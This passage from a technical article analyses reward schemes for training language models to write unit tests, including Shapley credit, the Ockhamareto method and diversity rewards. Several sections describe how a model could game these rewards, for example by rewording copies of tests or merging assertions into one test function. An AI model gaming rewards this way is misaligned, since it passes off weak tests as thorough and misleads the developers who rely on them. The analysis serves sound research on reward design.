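Even with an error-free kill matrix, the training program needs a rule for dividing credit when several tests cover the same branch or kill the same mutant. It also needs a penalty for each extra test, because a model rewarded for every new kill can keep adding tests that achieve very little.

### Three ways to divide the credit

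Suppose a model writes the tests A, B, D and E for `postage`, in that order. The suite covers all ten branches, but A and B cover the same six. The table shows the reward for each test under three rules.

| Test | Leave-one-out | First-to-cover | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 10 | 10 |

Leave-one-out credit is the coverage a test adds to the rest of the finished suite. Tests A and B therefore both earn zero, although removing both would lose six branches. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) call this mutual masking in *Breaking Winner-Takes-All*.

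First-to-cover credit is the marginal reward described earlier, which measures a test's gain over only the tests written before it. If the model had written B first, B would have earned the credit for A's six branches.

The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, removes this dependence on order by averaging a test's marginal gain over every possible order. For coverage, the average is easy to find. If n_b tests run branch b, each of them is equally likely to come first, so each earns 1/n_b of the branch:

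φ(t) = Σ 1/n_b, summed over the branches b that t runs.

Tests A and B share six branches and split the credit equally, so they earn 3 each. Equal splitting also works for mutants, and a kill matrix already records which tests kill each one, so no extra test runs are needed. For other measures of value, the number of subsets to check doubles with each added item. Chen and colleagues calculate credit exactly for groups of up to eight items and sample random orders for larger groups.

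### What each rule teaches about copies

Under first-to-cover, the model learns to write one test of an ordinary parcel and then move on. Leave-one-out withholds credit even from the first such test if another test covers the same branches. If training compares each test's credit with the suite's average of 1, both A and B become less likely. The model may then write too few tests of ordinary parcels, until some suites have none and covering those six branches earns credit again.

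The Shapley value penalizes copies the least. B earns 3 and E earns 1, so a duplicate of a broad test earns three times as much as the only test of an unknown kind. Even with five tests like A in the suite, each would earn 1.2, still more than E. The second copy lowers the first copy's score, but this doesn't discourage the model from writing it if each test's update uses only that test's own share.

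The ranking changes when the model writes each test without access to the others, as in CURE, which samples tests separately. If a model writes only A or D and draws two tests independently, two copies of A cover six branches, two copies of D cover three, and one of each covers nine. Average coverage peaks at seven branches, when the model writes A two thirds of the time.

Leave-one-out leads to this mix. When the model writes A two thirds of the time, A earns an average of 2 (six branches in the one third of cases where the other test is D) and so does D (three branches in the two thirds of cases where the other test is A), so neither becomes more likely. The Shapley value gives A an average of 4 and D only 2.5 at that mix. A earns more than D at every mix, so training ends with a model that always writes A and covers six branches. First-to-cover gives the same averages as the Shapley value,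 because either draw is equally likely to come first.

Mutual masking is therefore the right signal for independent draws, since a second A adds nothing to the pair. When a model writes the whole suite in one output, it can see A before it writes the next test, so first-to-cover becomes more useful. After A, another A gets zero and D gets 3. Leave-one-out would also take away the first A's credit because of the later copy.

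Chen and colleagues apply the Shapley value to whole answers to maths problems. Their program samples eight answers and keeps the total reward equal to the number of correct ones, but gives a larger share to correct answers that differ in meaning. The incentive to differ can be weak. With the method's scaling constant set to 1 for illustration, two identical correct answers and one unrelated correct answer receive 0.92, 0.92 and 1.16. A third identical answer would have received 1, so trying a different answer raises the expected reward only if it has at least an 86% chance of being correct.

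Leave-one-out contributions can also be used as weights instead of as a reward. *Pushing Biomolecular Utility-Diversity Frontiers with Supergroup Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a method that scores the diversity of a group and then gives members with larger leave-one-out contributions more of that score. With its formula and a temperature of 1, A, B, D and E would receive 0.25, 0.25, 2.92 and 0.57 times the average share. The weighting keeps the total fixed, but A and B still mask each other's contributions.

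### Size control in earlier test generators

None of these rules penalises a useful test for adding to the suite's size. Developers of evolutionary test generators faced this problem long before language models. Such a generator keeps a population of candidates, recombines and alters them at random, and favours those with the best scores.

Many early generators searched for a separate test for each branch. Fraser and Arcuri (2011), in *Evolutionary Generation of Whole Test Suites*, objected that branches aren't independent and that the search for a particular branch may fail. Their tool EvoSuite evolves complete suites and scores each as a whole, so covering a branch twice earns no extra credit.

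In *It is Not the Length that Matters* (2011), Fraser and Arcuri studied length bloat within a single test, which is a sequence of statements. In one search for a test of a difficult branch, the tests grew to thousands of statements and would eventually have used up all the memory. According to Fraser and Arcuri, bloat arises when longer candidates bring negligible improvements in the score.

They describe two earlier ways to include size in the score. One multiplies coverage by 1,000 and subtracts the number of function calls, so covering one more item offsets up to 1,000 additional calls. The other gives shorter tests a bonus so small that any gain in coverage outweighs it.

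The first method sets how much coverage a test must add to be kept, and it is hard to find one value that suits every function. For `postage`, a penalty of half a branch per test would remove B and keep E, while a penalty of 1.5 branches would remove both. If the reward measures coverage as a share of branches, a penalty of 0.05 per test would keep E in a function with ten branches but remove an equally useful test in a function with 100.

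Fraser and Arcuri avoided an exchange rate by using length only to break ties. They compared this rule with four other controls:

- a fixed maximum length
- a limit of twice the length of the best current test
- a rule that offspring with no better score can't be longer than their parents
- a way of recombining tests that never makes them longer than the longer parent, apart from statements needed to repair them

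They tried every combination of the five controls, with three limits on the length of the starting tests, on 100 difficult branches from Java projects. Each combination had 25 runs per branch. Without any control, the search succeeded in 19% to 29% of runs, depending on the length limit. The best-ranked combination, which used every control except the last, succeeded in 46%. Every combination with the tie-breaking rule ranked above every combination without it.

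Controlling test length improved the search as well as the tests, probably because short tests run faster and leave time for more attempts. *Handling test length bloat* (2013) returns to the problem.

Using suite size only to break ties is harder with GRPO. An evolutionary search can select by rank alone, but a GRPO advantage depends on how far apart the rewards are. For a function with 500 mutants and suites of up to 20 tests, the penalty per test must stay below 0.0001 so that the total penalty never outweighs killing one more mutant. A difference that small would hardly affect training unless the advantages are also divided by the group's standard deviation and the suites' rewards are otherwise equal.

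### Ockhamareto rewards suites that no other suite beats

Ockhamareto, which Huang and colleagues published in August 2026, is meant to limit suite size without a fixed penalty per test. The model writes a whole suite in each output, and the training program compares eight suites for the same function. A suite's quality, which is the basic reward, is 0.2 times the share of passing tests plus 0.8 times the mutation score, or zero if the suite fails to run.

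The program then looks for suites on the Pareto front. One suite dominates another if it has at least the same quality with no more tests, and is strictly better in one of the two respects. A suite is on the front if no other suite in the group dominates it. Each suite on the front earns a bonus of

b = W_P + W_N · rank,

where both weights are 0.15 by default and the rank lies between 0 and 1, with higher values for fewer tests. The examples below assume that the smallest suite on the front has a rank of 1 and the largest a rank of 0.

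Here is a group of four suites for `postage`, scored on the five mutants:

| Suite | Quality | On the front? | Quality plus bonus | Advantage without bonus | Advantage with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, D, E | 1.00 | yes | 1.15 | +0.16 | +0.20 |
| A, B, D, E | 1.00 | no | 1.00 | +0.16 | +0.05 |
| A, D, E | 0.84 | no | 0.84 | 0.00 | −0.11 |
| D | 0.52 | yes | 0.82 | −0.32 | −0.13 |

With the bonus, the suite that includes the redundant test A has a much smaller advantage than the suite without it. A plain suite-level reward couldn't produce this difference.

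The last row shows a weakness. D kills only two of the five mutants but earns the largest bonus, because no other suite is as small. Huang and colleagues write that any suite that gives up quality to be smaller is dominated by a larger and better neighbour. Their definition contradicts this, since it never lets a larger suite dominate a smaller one. They later say, correctly, that neither suite dominates when one has an extra test and an extra kill. The formula would also admit an empty suite with a quality of zero, unless the code excludes it.

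The rank term also lets a smaller size make up for lower quality again. A one-test suite with a quality of 0.40 gets a reward of 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.70. If the largest suite on the front has five tests and a quality of 0.52, it gets 0.52 + 0.15 = 0.67. The weaker suite gets the higher reward, even though the better one could have a mutation score 15 percentage points higher. In general, if the same share of tests passes in both, the smallest suite on the front can beat the largest with a mutation score up to 18.75 percentage points lower.

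The penalty for an extra test then depends on which other suites are in the group. If suites on the front range from one test to five, each extra test must raise the mutation score by about 4.7 points to offset its penalty. If the front contains only a three-test and a four-test suite, the fourth test must add 18.75 points. Setting W_N to zero would remove this penalty, but small, weak suites would still get the basic bonus.

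The bonus also detects a redundant test only when another suite does as well without it. If all eight suites contain A and B, they all earn the same bonus and the duplicate is not penalized. If the model leaves out the duplicate 5% of the time, about a third of groups of eight will contain a suite without it.

A model could also reduce the count without removing any checks. The program counts test functions, so a single function with all the assertions from B, D and E has a size of one and would dominate every other suite in the table. Merging is risky because one wrong expected value makes the whole test fail. A size measure based on statements, like Fraser and Arcuri's, would still count the merged assertions.

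### Credit for the tokens of each test

The second part of Ockhamareto credits individual tests. A passing test's score is the share of mutants that it is the first to kill, while a failing test receives a penalty. The program subtracts the suite's average from each score, multiplies the result by 0.5 and adds it to the advantage of every token in that test.

Huang and colleagues give an example with three tests that are the first to kill 40, 2 and 0 of 100 mutants.

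| Test | Share of mutants | Minus the average of 0.14 | Added to each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | +0.26 | +0.13 |
| 2 | 0.02 | −0.12 | −0.06 |
| 3 | 0.00 | −0.14 | −0.07 |

If the whole suite has an advantage of 0.05, the tokens of the first test get +0.18 and those of the other two get −0.01 and −0.02. Training can therefore teach the model to write more tests like the first without reinforcing the other two.

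Huang and colleagues call both of the other tests redundant, but the second kills two mutants that the first misses. Subtracting the average penalizes any test that contributes less than average, even if it adds something. In `postage`, tests B, A, D and E, in that order, kill 2, 0, 2 and 1 mutants that no earlier test killed, so the changes are +0.075, −0.125, +0.075 and −0.025. Training makes E slightly less likely relative to the rest of the suite, even though only E kills M5.

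Credit also depends on the order of the tests. If A comes before B, each is the first to kill one mutant, so A gets as much credit as B even though B kills every mutant that A does and one more. Huang and colleagues accept this bias because they want the model to put its strongest tests first, where developers are most likely to run them often. Their tools record the full kill matrix, so they could calculate leave-one-out or Shapley credit without running more tests.

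They also say that subtracting the average leaves the suite's overall advantage unchanged. This is true only if all the tests have the same number of tokens. Suppose the first test in their example has 60 tokens and the others have 20 each. The changes add up to

60 × 0.13 − 20 × 0.06 − 20 × 0.07 = +5.2,

which raises the average advantage per token by 0.052. If the first test has 20 tokens and the others have 60 each, the sum is −5.2. A suite thus gains if its most productive test is long and loses if that test is short, which is an odd effect for a method meant to encourage concise suites.

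In *ShapE-GRPO*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) state this condition for a similar method. Their model writes several suggestions in one output, and the best suggestion determines the reward. Each token receives its suggestion's Shapley value multiplied by the number of suggestions. For three suggestions rated 5, 4 and 3, the credits are 7.5, 4.5 and 3, and their average equals the set's reward of 5. They prove that the total over all tokens matches plain GRPO if the suggestions are equally long, and they report that lengths vary little in their summarization task.

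Unit tests may vary more in length, since one may need a single line and another a long setup. A simple correction is to subtract an average weighted by token count. With 60, 20 and 20 tokens, that average is 0.244 instead of 0.14, and the changes add up to zero.

About a third of the outputs received no such credit. To find where each test begins and ends, the program has to split the text into tokens again, and the result matched the original tokens in only 67.8% of cases. The model trained on the remaining suites with a single advantage for each. Mismatches are probably more common in long outputs, so bloated suites would be the least likely to receive the credit.

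### Better suites with about three tests

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on about 10,500 Python functions from real repositories. They evaluated it on 2,126 other functions from ULT, the benchmark used for *TestDecision*, and scored only the first five tests of each suite.

| Training | Mutation score | Branch coverage | Tests that pass | Average tests counted |
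|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5% | 20.5% | 27.6% | 2.53 |
| Plain GRPO | 18.9% | 28.7% | 42.0% | 3.43 |
| *MIST-RL*, reimplemented | 31.3% | 45.9% | 72.7% | 4.67 |
| Ockhamareto | 49.9% | 62.7% | 68.8% | 2.60 |

Ockhamareto kills far more mutants than *MIST-RL* with fewer tests, and having more valid tests can't explain the difference. Its first test kills 33.3% of the mutants, more than the first five *MIST-RL* tests combined.

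The last column is misleading, however. The other three models write an average of 12 to 16 tests per function, with a median of 11 or 12, so most of their suites should reach the limit of five. The untrained model's average of 2.53 makes sense only if suites that fail to run count as having no tests. Ockhamareto's figures fit this explanation. It writes 3.02 tests on average, about 85% of its suites are valid, and 85% of 3.02 is 2.57.

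The real difference in length is therefore larger than the table shows, about three tests compared with 12 to 16. But the rise from 2.53 to 3.43 under plain GRPO probably means more suites ran. Huang and colleagues interpret the rise as evidence that a suite-level mutation reward can't prevent bloat, but these numbers don't establish that.

The improvement over *MIST-RL* is smaller on the other four benchmarks.

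| Benchmark | *MIST-RL*: faults caught | *MIST-RL*: tests | Ockhamareto: faults caught | Ockhamareto: tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 74.5% | 4.94 | 81.6% | 3.10 |
| MBPP+ | 64.0% | 4.89 | 67.8% | 3.12 |
| CodeContests | 32.4% | 4.90 | 44.6% | 3.04 |
| TestGenEval-Lite | 18.4% | 5.00 | 23.1% | 3.33 |

The faults are mutants except in CodeContests, where they are wrong programs written by human contestants. Ockhamareto catches 12.2 points more of these programs, which is reassuring because the reward never included any. On TestGenEval-Lite, which contains code from large projects such as Django, only 57.6% of Ockhamareto's tests pass on the reference implementation, compared with 85.0% for *MIST-RL*. A developer would therefore have to discard or repair more of Ockhamareto's tests.

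Training also raised the mutation score on ULT for larger models from the same family, from 19.8% to 54.3% with 9 billion parameters and from 30.5% to 61.0% with 27 billion. The trained 4-billion-parameter model killed more mutants than the untrained 27-billion-parameter model.

### What each part contributes

To separate the effects of the two parts, Huang and colleagues trained two versions, each with one part removed. The comparison also includes plain GRPO, which uses the same quality score with neither part.

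| Version | Mutation score | Tests that pass | Average tests counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 49.9% | 68.8% | 2.60 |
| Size bonus only | 41.2% | 77.1% | 3.07 |
| Credit for each test only | 40.0% | 67.2% | 3.21 |
| Neither (plain GRPO) | 18.9% | 42.0% | 3.43 |

Either part alone more than doubles the mutation score of plain GRPO, and adding the other raises it by another 9 to 10 points. The bonus for small suites helps surprisingly much with finding faults, likely in part because it also helps the model write tests that work. It raises the share of passing tests from 42.0% to 77.1%. A short suite has fewer chances for an error that stops the whole file from running.

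Plain GRPO is also a weak baseline. It barely beat the untrained model on HumanEval+ and did slightly worse than it on MBPP+, CodeContests and TestGenEval-Lite. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how poorly plain GRPO learned.

The ablations are less informative about size. Counts stop at five and probably include broken suites as zero, so an average of 3.21 could come from four-test suites that usually run or from much longer suites that often don't. The lengths of the complete suites would show which is the case.

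Changing the weights causes the same difficulty. Raising the weight on each test's credit from 0.5 to 0.75 lowered the average number of tests from 2.60 to 2.18, but the share of valid suites also fell, from about 85% to 73%. Dividing each average by its share gives about three tests per valid suite in both cases. The stronger credit seems to have produced more invalid suites without making the valid ones shorter. The mutation score also dropped to 43.1%.

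Doubling both weights of the size bonus to 0.30 lowered the average count to 2.31 and the mutation score to 47.2%. The weights still determine how much fault detection the model gives up for a smaller suite, even though the Pareto front has no explicit penalty for size. The reported scores may be somewhat optimistic, because Huang and colleagues chose the training step with the highest mutation score for each setting of the credit weight.

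### Was *MIST-RL* at a disadvantage?

Huang and colleagues reimplemented *MIST-RL* on Qwen3.5-4B with their own training data instead of using the original model. This makes the models easier to compare, but the comparison depends on whether they interpreted the method correctly.

They describe *MIST-RL* as writing one test per rollout, with feedback after each test. The account by Zhu and colleagues is less clear. In their formal description, each test is a separate step that depends on the earlier ones. But they prompt the model for a complete test class in a single answer, and their pseudocode splits a finished suite into tests before scoring them. The two descriptions are compatible, because a model writing one long answer can also see the tests it has already written. On this reading, *MIST-RL* writes a suite in one output, as Ockhamareto does.

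The difference matters because the evaluation asked every model for a whole suite in one output. If the reimplementation learned to write one test at a time, it never learned when to end a suite. That could explain why it wrote a median of 13 tests on TestGenEval-Lite, while Zhu and colleagues' own model averaged five to six on their benchmarks. Differences in the base models and the functions tested could also account for the gap.

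Truncation may add to the disadvantage. Plain GRPO's reward covers the whole suite, so it gives the model no incentive to put its best tests first, but only the first five tests count. A fairer comparison would train *MIST-RL* on complete suites, or let the reimplementation write its tests one at a time with feedback, and then compare both methods at several suite sizes. Ockhamareto beats this version of *MIST-RL* under these conditions, but the size of its advantage over the original method is uncertain.

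### How many tests does a function need?

Huang and colleagues also used their models to estimate how many tests are worth keeping. For each of 100 functions chosen at random from ULT, they sampled 50 suites from each of the four models, and about 165 of the 200 were valid. They combined each function's suites into one Pareto front and found its knee, the point after which further tests add much less. In `postage`, the best suites of one, two and three tests cover six, nine and ten branches, so the knee is at about two tests.

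The knee was at three tests for the median function and ranged from one to 14. On average, the best suites with at most three tests killed 50.0% of the mutants, about 94% as many as the best suites with at most five tests. Neither the number of lines nor the number of independent paths through a function predicted the knee (correlations were between −0.02 and 0.08), so a rule that gives longer functions more tests would often be wrong.

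The median of three partly depends on which models supplied the suites. Ockhamareto contributed 60.8% of the points on the fronts, and in the main evaluation at least 90% of its suites had no more than three tests. With a different generator, the knee might have been at a different suite size. The fronts also contain the best of about 165 suites, chosen after they were run on the mutants, so a developer who generates one suite should expect less from three tests.

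Huang and colleagues warn that a suite picked without finding the front is almost certainly suboptimal, because a median of 97% of the suites were dominated. We can infer little from this figure about the quality of a typical suite. The median front has only two points, so nearly all of 165 suites will be dominated even if many are only slightly worse than the best.

The knees range from one to 14 tests, but the trained model writes three tests for almost every function and never more than six. Comparing suites within each function should let it learn a different size for each one. When the knee is at one or two tests, the model probably still writes surplus tests. For the three functions with knees at 12 or more, it stops long before further tests cease to be useful.

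## Do diversity measures prevent near-duplicates?

Rewarding marginal gain requires running every test, and if gain is measured in mutants killed, running each test on every mutant too. Rewarding a test for being different from the others takes less compute, and assumes that different tests check different things. But difference is only a proxy for marginal gain, and a model can often increase it without checking anything new.

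### How far apart are two tests?

A common measure is the Jaccard distance between two sets, the share of their combined elements that they don't have in common:

d(X, Y) = 1 − |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|.

Tests A and B of `postage` run the same branches, so their distance is 0. A and C run seven branches between them and share five, so their distance is 2/7, or 0.29. A and D share none, so their distance is 1.

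The same formula works for the mutants that each test kills, or for the names and constants in its text. The table below adds two tests to the usual five. One is A in other words:

```python
weights = [1.5, 7.25]
total = postage("parcel", weights)
assert total == 8
```

The other prices an empty parcel, `postage("parcel", []) == 0`. It runs branches 1, 3 and 6 and kills none of the five mutants.

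| Test compared with A | Distance by names and constants | Distance by branches | Distance by kills | Branches it adds to A | Kills it adds to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reworded | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.33 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0.91 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| E | 0.71 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Empty parcel | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Measured by text distance, the reworded copy is twice as far from A as B is, although only B kills an additional mutant. A model rewarded for this distance could earn the reward by repeatedly changing names and numbers.

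Other comparisons that don't run the code have similar weaknesses. Syntax trees without names and constants are identical for A, B and C, so comparing them misses C's new branch, yet the reworded copy still looks different because of its extra variables. Embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, should be less affected by renaming, but they are unlikely to reflect that the weights in B add up to exactly 20. Distance between inputs doesn't reflect this either. A parcel with weights [1, 1000] is much further from A than B is, but it misses the threshold fault that B catches.

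Distances based on behaviour ignore a test's wording, but they can reward useless tests. The empty-parcel test is further from A than C is when distance is measured by branches covered, although only C adds a new branch. When distance is measured by mutants killed, a test that kills none is at the maximum distance from every test that kills some. Using a distance also doesn't reduce the number of test runs, because the training program can calculate the marginal gain from the same branch or kill data.

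### Scoring a whole suite

A reward for a suite has to combine these distances into one number. Three ways to do this, applied to branches, give the following scores:

| Suite | Branches covered | Mean distance between pairs | Sum of distances to nearest neighbour | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, E | 4 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3 |
| C, D, E | 9 | 0.96 | 2.75 | 17 |
| A, D, E | 10 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 18 |
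| A, B, D, E | 10 | 0.83 | 2.00 | 0 |
| A, C, D, E | 10 | 0.86 | 2.45 | 27 |

All three scores fall when B joins A, D and E. But the mean also falls when C joins D and E, even though C adds five branches. The mean becomes less sensitive to copies as the suite grows. Adding one copy to ten tests that share no branches lowers it only from 1 to 0.98. The nearest-neighbour sum falls more, because a copy adds nothing to it and reduces the original's distance to zero.

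The determinant treats each test as a vector, here its row in the branch matrix V that also gives the rank. The score is

G = det(V Vᵀ),

the squared volume of the box that the vectors span. Two identical rows flatten the box, so the volume is zero. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, therefore delete duplicates before they calculate it. The score is also zero whenever there are more tests than features, so it would be zero for any eleven tests of `postage`.

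As a reward, the determinant also gives a suite with one duplicate the same score as a suite made entirely of copies, so the model can't learn that removing some of the copies is progress. A standard fix is to add a small constant to each diagonal entry of V Vᵀ, but whether this penalizes duplicates depends on the constant. Adding the duplicate B to A, D and E lowers the score from 18.3 to 0.4 when the constant is 0.01, but raises it from 56 to 104 when the constant is 1. The determinant, like the rank, also rises when C joins A, D and E, although C covers no new branch.

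Compression gives a measure that works on any kind of data. Feldt, Poulding and colleagues (2015), in *Test Set Diameter*, use the fact that a compression program stores repeated material only once. If C(X) is the compressed length of a set of tests X joined together, they start from

NCD₁(X) = (C(X) − min C(x)) / max C(X \ {x}),

where the minimum is over single tests and the maximum is over the sets left after removing one test. The test set diameter is the largest value of this ratio for X or any smaller set of at least two tests within it. For two identical tests it is close to 0, and for two unrelated ones close to 1.

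Adding a test to the suite can never lower the diameter, because the definition takes a maximum over subsets. As with the marginal reward, a copy earns roughly nothing but isn't penalized. Short tests are also hard to compress. Some of the faster compression programs that Feldt and colleagues tried don't compress texts under 128 bytes at all, and each one-line assertion for `postage` is shorter than that.

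### Choosing tests before running them

Software testing methods used the distance between tests long before language models. In adaptive random testing, as Feldt and colleagues describe it, a program generates random tests and keeps a test only if it is far from those already kept. The aim is to spread tests evenly over the possible inputs.

The time spent computing distances could instead go into running more random tests. If each new test is the best of ten random candidates, a suite of 1,000 tests takes about five million comparisons. For a function as fast as `postage`, random testing could run many extra inputs in that time. Feldt and colleagues acknowledge the same trade-off for their own measure. With it, selecting from 1,000 inputs of a couple of hundred bytes each took 40 to 60 minutes on a 2012 laptop, or about three seconds per input.

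Three seconds is worth spending if running a test takes longer, or if a person has to work out the expected result. Feldt and colleagues wanted to choose inputs before the software exists. They generated inputs for three Java libraries and compared selection by diameter with random selection from a pool of 250. Selection by diameter reached the same coverage with far fewer inputs, but it picked the longest inputs first, with a correlation of at least 0.93 between length and order of selection.

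When all inputs had nearly the same length, the advantage shrank but didn't disappear. Selection by diameter needed 49% to 70% fewer inputs than random selection to reach 95% of a greedy algorithm's coverage. In a small C program with 32 planted faults, it needed 45% fewer to find 95% of the faults that the greedy algorithm found. The greedy algorithm has to run every input, but it was substantially better than both at finding faults, so diversity doesn't replace execution when running every input is practical.

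It can also help when coverage itself is a poor guide. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested image classifiers, where coverage means how many of the network's neurons an input activates. They found no correlation between this coverage and the number of distinct faults, which they estimated by grouping similar misclassified images. The determinant, calculated from features of the images, did correlate with faults. This is weak evidence about ordinary code, where a branch is a much more meaningful unit than a neuron.

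### CovRL-Fuzz pays more for rare code

Rarity weighting measures difference from everything the generator has produced so far. *CovRL* (Eom, Jeong and Kwon, 2024) uses it to train a fuzzer for JavaScript engines, the programs that run code from web pages. A small language model fills gaps in existing JavaScript files, and the fuzzer keeps each result that reaches new code in the engine.

The reward gives each location b in the engine a weight

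w_b = log(N / (1 + d_b)) / √M,

where d_b is the number of kept tests that reached b, N is the number of different locations reached so far, and M is the size of the coverage map. A test that runs without an error earns the sum of the weights of its locations, rescaled to lie between 0.5 and 1. A syntax error costs 1 point and any other error 0.5.

These figures for `postage` leave out the rescaling and the factor √M. If the kept tests are A, D and E, each branch has been reached once, and the three tests would earn 9.7, 4.8 and 1.6. If seven kept tests run the same branches as A, another such test earns only 1.3, while D and E earn as much as before. The reward for testing an ordinary parcel shrinks as the model writes more such tests, which does not happen with per-test coverage.

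The weights come from the previous round of fuzzing, so copies within a round would all earn the same reward. The fuzzer keeps copies out of the training data through an older rule, which admits only tests that reach new code.

Eom and colleagues compared three rewards in five runs of five hours each. One reward is 1 point for any new coverage, and another is the share of all known coverage that a test reaches. The table shows the average number of edges (steps from one block of code to another) covered and, in brackets, the share of tests with errors.

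| Engine | Any new coverage | Share of all coverage | Rarity-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | 57,735 (72%) | 61,331 (74%) | 74,574 (62%) |
| JavaScriptCore | 49,083 (53%) | 43,369 (70%) | 58,340 (50%) |
| ChakraCore | 94,145 (68%) | 94,785 (65%) | 98,221 (58%) |
| JerryScript | 18,629 (73%) | 18,584 (75%) | 19,855 (59%) |

Rarity weighting beat the reward for new coverage on every engine, by margins ranging from 4% to 29%. It also produced more tests that ran without errors. On V8, their share rose from 28% to 38%, which could account for much of the gain.

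The comparison with the reward for new coverage may also be unfair. If the training data includes only tests that reach new code, as the published procedure describes, that reward is 1 for every example and can't make the model prefer one over another. This would explain why training with it did no better on V8 than ordinary fine-tuning without a reward, which reached 61,947 edges.

Rarely run code isn't always worth testing more. A branch may run rarely because it depends on timing, like the background reload of the price list. Rarity weighting would give that branch one of the highest weights and so increase the reward for noise.

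### EvoGPT varies the prompts instead of the reward

A generator can also add variety when it proposes tests, without changing the reward. *EvoGPT* (Broide, Stern and Mordoch, 2025) prompts OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini for 25 test suites for each Java class, using five prompts that each have their own temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. One prompt asks for ordinary unit tests, another for boundary cases, and another for as few tests as possible with one assertion each. An evolutionary algorithm then improves the suites based on their coverage and mutation score. When two pairs of suites score equally, it prefers the smaller pair. If progress stalls, EvoGPT uses the five prompts and their temperatures again to generate more tests for the uncovered branches and surviving mutants.

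This design avoids much of the risk of gaming, because a test that merely looks different earns no credit. On 17 Java projects, the resulting suites killed 87% of the mutants on average, compared with 69% for EvoSuite and 78% for TestART, another generator that uses a language model. But EvoGPT cost $0.32 per class and TestART $0.01, so the comparison doesn't isolate diversity. An ablation that adds one component at a time comes closer:

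| Version | Branch coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| Language model only, one configuration | 80.8% | 80.1% |
| + evolutionary algorithm | 82.1% | 80.8% |
| + varied temperatures | 84.6% | 81.3% |
| + varied prompts | 85.5% | 82.0% |
| + new tests when progress stalls, one configuration | 89.0% | 85.0% |
| + varied configurations for those tests | 90.0% | 87.0% |

The three steps that add variety raise the mutation score by 3.2 points in total, a little less than half of the overall gain. These points may not come from variety itself, because the prompts differ in quality as well as emphasis, and several include instructions to write stronger assertions or tests that expose bugs. A fairer control would use the best single prompt for all 25 suites.

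Broide and colleagues also compared the starting suites using Jaccard similarity on features such as assertion types, constants and method calls. Similarity averaged 0.526 between suites from the same configuration and 0.476 between suites from different configurations. The difference is small, and because constants count as features, some of it may come from changes no more meaningful than the new weights in the reworded copy of A.

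### Adding a diversity term to GRPO

Diversity is still an unusual reward for software tasks. In their survey, Masud and colleagues sort the rewards in use up to the end of 2025 into five types (execution, similarity to a reference, retrieval, coverage and preference), and none is diversity. Experiments from other fields show what could go wrong if a test generator were rewarded for diversity.

The simplest version fails completely. Suppose the model samples tests separately, and each test i receives its own quality qᵢ plus λ times the diversity D of the whole group. GRPO subtracts the group's average, which also contains λD, so

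Aᵢ = (qᵢ + λD) − (q̄ + λD) = qᵢ − q̄.

GRPO cancels a diversity term D that is the same for every output in a group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) demonstrates this effect and proposes Team-GRPO, a variant that keeps the shared term. In one experiment with K = 2, the collapse rate after 200 steps was 96.5% with GRPO and 0.5% with Team-GRPO. The problem doesn't arise if each output is a whole suite and D measures the variety inside it, because D then differs between outputs.

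Rewarding each test for its own distance from the others also avoids the cancellation, but the result depends on how that distance is combined with the number of branches. For the earlier model that draws two tests and writes only A or D, the best mix was A two thirds of the time. If the reward is the number of branches plus λ times the distance to the other test, the model collapses to A unless λ exceeds 3, and it reaches the best mix only at λ = 9. Multiplying the number of branches by the distance instead leads training to the best mix, with no weight to tune.

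*Creative Priming* (2026) describes such a multiplicative reward for open-ended text. It also suits tests because an invalid test has a quality of zero and so earns nothing, however unusual it is. But multiplication works this well here only because A and D share no branches. The empty parcel test runs three branches and is at a distance of 0.5 from A, so it would earn 1.5 points next to A while adding nothing.

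Two projects apply related ideas to code that describes hardware. *RTLSeek* (2026) first rewards structural variety among designs with valid syntax, then later adds a reward for correct behaviour. *Pareto-Optimal RTL Code Generation via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2026) works without a distance measure. When the reward depended only on passing a testbench, the hardware equivalent of a test suite, the model often produced the same circuit repeatedly. Rewarding each circuit for its contribution to the Pareto front gave the greatest variety with both models tested. This suggests that rewarding marginal contribution can produce variety, although circuits with different trade-offs are not the same as tests that catch different faults.

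If a training program uses a distance, the choice of measure affects how easily the model can exploit it. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) uses measures of wording and meaning only for evaluation, and keeps them out of its GRPO reward because they are vulnerable to reward hacking. The same approach would suit tests, because a few new names move the reworded copy so far from A.

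### When coverage has run out

A diversity term has the most influence when every suite in a group scores the same, because GRPO then has no score differences to learn from. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) adds a diversity reward partly to make the scores differ again. Suppose a group contains only the suites {A, D, E} and {A, B, D, E}, which both cover all ten branches. The mean distance between the tests' branch sets is 1 for the shorter suite and 0.83 for the longer one, so training with a diversity reward would discourage B.

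That removes a test that duplicates another's branch coverage but is also the only test of the surcharge threshold. A reward for distance between inputs wouldn't penalize B as a duplicate, and results from Feldt and colleagues suggest that spreading inputs out finds faults sooner than choosing them at random. But the distance reward would favour a parcel weighing 1,000 even more than B, and it gives no particular reason to try a total of exactly 20. Rewarding the kill of a mutant such as M2 does favour that total, so new kills are a better signal for a program that has the resources to run mutants.

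## What is lost when duplicates are removed after generation?

A developer can also leave the reward unchanged and apply suite minimization, which reduces the finished suite to a smaller subset that still meets a stated criterion. This works on tests from any source and needs no training. But the smaller suite can meet the criterion and still miss faults that the deleted tests would have caught.

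### Choosing the smallest suite

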